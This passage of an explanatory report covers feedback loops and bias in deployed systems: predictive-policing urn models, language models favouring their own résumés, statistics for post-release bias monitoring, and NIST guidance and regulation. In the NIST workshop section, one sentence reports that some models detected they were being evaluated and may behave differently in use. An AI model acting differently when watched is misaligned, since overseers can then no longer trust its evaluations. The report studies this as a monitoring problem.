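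A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it does have their details. Valdrighi and colleagues propose combining those details with a plausible range for their chance of repaying, then training the model for the worst case within that range. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. A narrower range gives a stronger guarantee, so the lender still needs some outside knowledge of the people it rejects.

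### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer, two areas and an urn. The urn starts with a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. No crimes are recorded in the other area that day, so no balls are added for it.

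Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area, and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The patrols should be split evenly. But the next ball added has a 60% chance of being red, so the expected share of red balls after it is (60 + 0.6)/101, or 60%. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the split doesn't tend to move toward 50/50.

Chance can still shift the long-run share of patrols in area A, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. With 60 balls for A and 40 for the other area at the start, about 95% of runs end with between 50% and 69% of patrols in A. With 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%. Sending the officer to a random area each day would eventually show that the two areas have equal crime rates.

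Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. The officer should spend 52% of days in B, but the patrols drift towards B until B gets all of them. If patrols start evenly split, B produces 11 of every 21 new records. This raises B's share of patrols, which in turn raises its share of the next records.

Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, but it can take a very long time. With 50 balls of each colour at the start, B would typically reach 60% of patrols only after about 7,000 records, and two-thirds after about 150,000. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the software discards old records, because each new record then counts for more.

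The researchers also ran simulations with historical drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of actual drug use. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the estimates implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to one of them, but the urn model eventually sent all patrols there. The researchers then simulated a year of patrols 300 times with PredPol, a widely known policing program. The results varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right split. The historical records were real, but the patrols and new crimes were simulated, so the study shows only what could happen in a city.

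### Why the police's own records would hide the error

A tester who compared the forecasts with new police records would find nothing wrong. With equal crime rates and patrols split 60/40, the software predicts that 60% of recorded crime will come from area A, and on average 60% does. Once all patrols go to area B, all the records come from B too, and the forecast appears perfectly accurate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes more generally that feedback loops can bias an evaluation when past decisions influence the sample.

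A tester who also had the patrol logs could catch the first error. If the officer found 60 crimes in 600 visits to A and 40 in 400 visits to B, the rate is 10% in both. But this works only if the officer still visits both areas and crime is equally easy to find in each.

### Correcting the loop, and what dampens it

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from the area that gets more patrols. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes they discover there and 10% of those from B. If crime rates are equal, records from the two areas then accumulate at the same pace, and the split moves towards 50/50. The police can apply this correction to the records they feed into PredPol without changing the program. In the Oakland simulations, it brought the forecasts close to the right split, though they remained noisy.

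If patrols are split 90/10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the method discards 82% of discovered crimes. Giving less weight to records from more heavily patrolled areas would correct the same imbalance without discarding any. Both approaches require the police to know how likely each area was to get a patrol, and both assume that officers discover crime at its true rate. If officers stop people more readily in one area, the correction will preserve that bias.

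Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they can come from both areas, wherever the officer goes. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to two invented pairs of crime rates. The last column assumes that reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and that residents report crime at its true rate.

| Crime rates in A and B | Correct share of patrols for B | Long-run share, discovered crimes only | Long-run share, with reports |
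|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |

When areas have similar crime rates, crime reports from the public remove nearly all of the error. More error remains when the rates differ more, which is also when sending patrols to the right places matters most. Reports may help less in practice, because people in some areas call the police less often and the presence of patrols may affect how many people call.

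### Users who leave

Schwartz and colleagues describe another kind of loop, in which people use a system less if it serves them badly, and developers then train it on data from the most frequent users. Their example is voice assistants, which non-native English speakers are less likely to use.

A system can look better without improving if the people it serves worst stop using it. Suppose a voice assistant has 900 users who are native speakers and misunderstands 5% of their requests. It also has 100 users who are non-native speakers, and it misunderstands 15% of requests from half of them and 35% from the other half. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the overall error rate is 7% and the disparity between the groups is 20 percentage points. If the 50 worst-served users give up, a developer who looks only at current users will see the error rate fall to 5.5% and the disparity to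 10 points.

SP 1270 uses the voice assistant as an example but gives no measurements. To find out whether this happens with a particular product, the developer would have to track who stops using the product and ask them why.

### Models that screen model-written applications

A feedback loop may also be forming in hiring, where applicants use language models to write applications and employers use them to screen those applications. If a screening model scores text in its own style higher, the applications it shortlists will tend to be in that style. An employer that trains or tests its next model on those applications could then reinforce the bias.

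There is good evidence that language models favour résumés they wrote themselves. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had language models produce their own versions. Major models favoured their own versions over the human ones even after the researchers controlled for quality, with a bias of 67% to 82% on the study's measure. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. DeepSeek-V3 also favoured its own text over that of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent pattern.

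In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score them. The scoring models marked down letters from the two small models that an applicant could run free on a laptop. In the worst pairing, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker candidates because of the model that wrote their letter. A bias test that compares only race and gender could miss this disadvantage.

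Giving the scoring models a candidate's CV reduced the largest average advantage for any writing model from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a ten-point scale, because the CV provided other evidence to judge by. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling models to ignore who or what wrote a résumé, or taking a vote among several models, reduced the preference for a model's own text over human writing by 17% to 63%.

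Both studies were controlled experiments, and neither followed an employer through repeated rounds of hiring. Xu and colleagues suggest that the favoured style could become locked in over time, but they did not measure this. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of data from a real job market, Freelancer.com, which estimated that widespread use of AI made written applications less informative and led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. This is evidence that AI-written applications make it harder to identify good workers, but not that screening models have begun to reinforce their own preferences.

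## Monitoring for bias after release: what it takes and what it can detect

Some kinds of bias show up only if someone keeps measuring a system while people use it. In SP 1270, Schwartz and colleagues recommend running additional software alongside a deployed system to monitor it for bias and alert staff to possible problems. The software can compare groups only if it has data on who belongs to them, so Schwartz and colleagues also recommend collecting demographic data from active users. Users should have a way to report errors and seek recourse, and organisations should repeat their impact assessments after release.

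### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST returned to the problem in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), says that laboratory measurements "may differ from risks that emerge in operational, real-world settings". A later chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists the outcomes that organisations should work towards, several of which concern monitoring.

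| Provision | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.3 | Demonstrate the system's performance in conditions similar to those of deployment |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor how the system and its components behave in production |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias and document the results |
| Measure 3 | Track known, unanticipated and emergent risks over time, and let users and affected communities report problems and appeal |
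| Measure 4 | Ask domain experts and users whether the measurements suit the setting, and identify improvements or declines in performance |
| Manage 2.4 | Assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use |
| Manage 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan that covers user input, appeals, incident response and decommissioning |

An organisation could test for bias once before release, monitor only speed and accuracy afterwards, and argue that it had followed both Measure 2.4, which doesn't mention bias, and Measure 2.11, which doesn't mention production. That would be hard to reconcile with NIST's general advice to test systems "regularly while in operation", but an organisation working through the measures one at a time might not notice the conflict.

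NIST also leaves each organisation to decide which metric to use, how often to check it and how large a disparity to tolerate. But it says that if a system is causing severe harm, deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

### From logged decisions to a disparity

Suppose a welfare office wants to monitor a model that selects applications for investigation. It starts by logging each of the model's decisions, along with the score, the threshold, the model version and what the caseworker did next. The office needs the version number to tell whether a new disparity came from a software update or from a change in who applies, and it needs the record of what the caseworker did to separate the model's bias from the caseworker's.

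The office then needs each applicant's group, which it can ask for, take from existing records or infer from details such as names and addresses. Whether it also needs outcomes depends on the metric. It can compare the shares of each group that the model flags without any outcomes. The false positive share and the false discovery rate require outcomes only for flagged applications, and investigators already supply those outcomes. For the false positive rate, the office also needs to know how many applicants the model was right not to flag, so it has to investigate some unflagged applicants.

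Next, the office calculates the disparity and compares it with a limit, which it should set in advance so that it can't choose one the system happens to meet. If the disparity exceeds the limit, staff look for the cause, beginning with errors in the logs and changes in the population. They may then adjust the threshold, retrain the model and test it again, or withdraw it, as Amsterdam did after its live pilot.

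Until outcomes are available, the office can watch for drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. Drift is a reason to repeat the bias test, but the office cannot tell from drift alone whether any group is worse off, or which one.

Complaints are another early source of evidence, but a poor measure of disparity. Suppose the model wrongly flags 80 people in group A and 120 in group B. If half of those in A and a quarter of those in B appeal, the office receives 40 appeals from A and 30 from B. Counting appeals would suggest that A fares worse.

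### How many people a monitor needs

A monitor has to distinguish a real disparity from chance. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that the system wrongly flags. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no disparity, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a disparity of the stated size.

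With shares of 10% and 12.2%, the formula gives about 3,200 people per group. If these were the true shares for men and women in Amsterdam's live pilot, and half of its nearly 1,600 applications came from women, the city had about a 29% chance of detecting the disparity. For an 80% chance, the pilot would have had to run for a year instead of about three months.

Disparities are harder to detect when one group is small. If the group with the 12.2% share makes up only one in 20 applicants, the office needs about 36,000 applications, compared with 6,400 when the groups are equal in size. Large disparities are much easier to detect. The last column of this table shows the effect of guessing people's groups and getting one in five wrong at random.

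| Share wrongly flagged in A and B | People needed per group, membership known | People needed per group, 20% of guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 550 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,900 |
| 10% and 12.2% | 3,200 | 8,900 |

Detecting a disparity is also easier than showing that it exceeds a limit. If the office observes shares of 10% and 12.2% among 3,200 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points. The office can tell that there is a disparity, but not whether it exceeds a limit of 2 percentage points. To show that a true difference of 2.2 points exceeds that limit, it would need hundreds of thousands of people per group. An organisation therefore has to decide beforehand what to do when the evidence is unclear. It could keep the system running until the evidence shows a breach, or suspend it until the evidence shows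 compliance.

### When the monitor guesses people's groups

Random errors in group labels make a disparity look smaller. In the last row of the table, the people labelled A are 80% A and 20% B, so the system wrongly flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 12.2% = 10.44% of them. Among people labelled B, the figure is 11.76%. The measured difference is therefore 1.32 points, or 60% of the true 2.2. An office that knows how often its labels are wrong can divide by 0.6 to estimate the true difference, but it still needs the larger sample.

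Real errors are rarely random. Suppose each group has 1,000 members and the office infers membership from where people live. The north of the city has 800 members of B and 200 of A, and the south has 800 members of A and 200 of B. The office labels everyone in the north as B and everyone in the south as A, so it is again wrong about 20% of each group.

If the model wrongly flags 15% of people in the north and 10% in the south, regardless of group, the true shares are 11% for A and 14% for B. The office sees 10% for A and 15% for B, which overstates the disparity. If the model instead wrongly flags 30% of B's members in the south and 10% of everyone else, the true shares are 10% for A and 14% for B, but the office sees 14% for A and 10% for B. It may then adjust the model in favour of A, which was already better off.

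Dividing by 0.6 would make both mistakes worse. The office could instead ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to and compare the answers with its guesses. This works only if enough people answer and those who refuse do not differ much from those who reply.

### Repeated checks

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the office checks a fair system every month, using only that month's cases, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With five independent comparisons a month, the chance is about 95%. With one comparison a month, pooling all the data so far at each check lowers the chance from 46% to about 20%.

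Too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore the monitor. The office can reduce them by demanding stronger evidence at each check. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at or below 5%, but raises the number of people needed at each check from 3,200 to about 5,600 per group. Checking more often therefore doesn't necessarily find bias sooner.

### What practitioners told NIST

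In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may behave differently in use, which the paper gives as another reason to distrust tests run before release.

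NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An organisation could look for bias under several of these, but none is named for bias or prompts an organisation to look for it. One participant asked how to check that "certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event". The report lists this question among the difficulties of defining impact and offers no method for answering it.

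Many of the problems participants raised affect the procedure above. They described a lack of good ground truth, and according to one of the papers reviewed, correct labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They did not know how to tell when a model had become stale, or what baseline to measure drift against. They wanted to know what kinds of people were using a system, such as children or doctors, without collecting identifying details. Some organisations had no plan for what to do after a monitor found an anomaly.

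Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. In bias monitoring, an organisation may track the share of each group that a system flags, which is easy to compute, and neglect the people the system wrongly left out, who are hard to find.

The workshops and papers show which problems practitioners notice, but not how common each one is. Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI, so their findings may apply less well to a welfare office that uses one model and has one decision to record.

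### Field testing in the ARIA programme

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tries to observe some effects of real use before or without a full release, by having people use AI applications under what NIST calls "controlled real-world conditions". In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says that human testers can help reveal effects that nobody knew about in advance.

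In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without giving away the plot. The researchers tested them in three ways. Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application fail. In field testing, people given a task, such as planning a trip, exchanged messages with the application until they had the information they needed.

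NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the output was unfit for its intended use. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each application had a different task.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
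| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Two applications scored as riskier in field testing than with the fixed prompts, and the third scored as much less risky. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, since field testing also counted the users' own ratings and some extra questions. But each application's score still changes in the same direction when only the five questions that expert annotators answered for both kinds of test are averaged, which gives field scores of 2.13, 2.88 and 2.84.

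The scores support NIST's general warning about laboratory measurements, but they do not measure disparities between groups. They are also examples from a small pilot, and NIST is still developing ways to express the scores' uncertainty. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### Cost, privacy and harm before detection

Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. An organisation can spend less by tracking cheap measures continuously and checking outcomes only for a random sample. It can also spend more on monitoring systems that decide about benefits or medical care than on monitoring those that recommend films. But detecting a disparity still requires the sample sizes given above, and a small organisation may never handle enough cases to detect a modest one. Several organisations using the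 same model could pool their results if they use it in similar ways.

Privacy is harder to resolve, because an organisation that knows nothing about people's ethnicity or health cannot directly check whether its system disadvantages them. It can keep demographic data apart from the decision system and let analysts see only totals. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran the journalists' tests itself. Totals offer less protection for small groups, where a count of one or two can identify a person. Rao and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough either, since timestamps and activity details can reveal who someone is.

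Another objection is that monitoring finds harm only after people have suffered it. In the example where the shares wrongly flagged are 10% in A and 12.2% in B, by the time the office has data on 3,200 people in each group, the model has wrongly flagged about 70 more people in B than it would have at A's rate. With shares of 10% and 20%, the figure is about 20, because the office detects the larger disparity sooner. These counts are based on sample sizes that give an 80% chance of detection, so in one case in five the harm continues for longer.

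A pilot in which the model scores real cases but the scores do not affect anyone can avoid much of this harm. Amsterdam's first trial worked this way. But because the scores have no effect, applicants have no reason to change what they write, caseworkers do not start to rely on the scores, and the model's decisions do not shape the next set of records. The pilot therefore cannot show how people respond to the model or whether feedback loops develop, so the office still needs to monitor the system once it has real effects.

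Live monitoring can also turn people into test subjects without their agreement. Under Measure 2.2, NIST asks that evaluations involving human subjects meet the requirements that protect them. Yet one workshop participant complained that approval can take months even for studies exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. If a system is already in use, delaying the study does not protect people from the system, which keeps making decisions about them while nobody measures the results. The objection that people have not agreed to be tested has more force when an organisation releases a system early to learn from it, or randomly selects people to investigate who would not otherwise have been investigated.

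### What the law requires, and the revision of the framework

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

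In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using such systems. The memorandum covers agencies' own use of AI, not private companies'. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating AI, including in credit decisions. Performance monitoring is one component of that framework.

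The AI Risk Management Framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Among the provisions that accompany those on monitoring, the clearest match is Govern 3, under which organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". The instruction does not list fairness or bias, which Measure 2.11 covers, so NIST could carry it out without changing that provision.

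NIST says on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that version 1.0, published in 2023, is "being revised". It had not published a replacement by the end of November 2026, and version 1.0 was still current.
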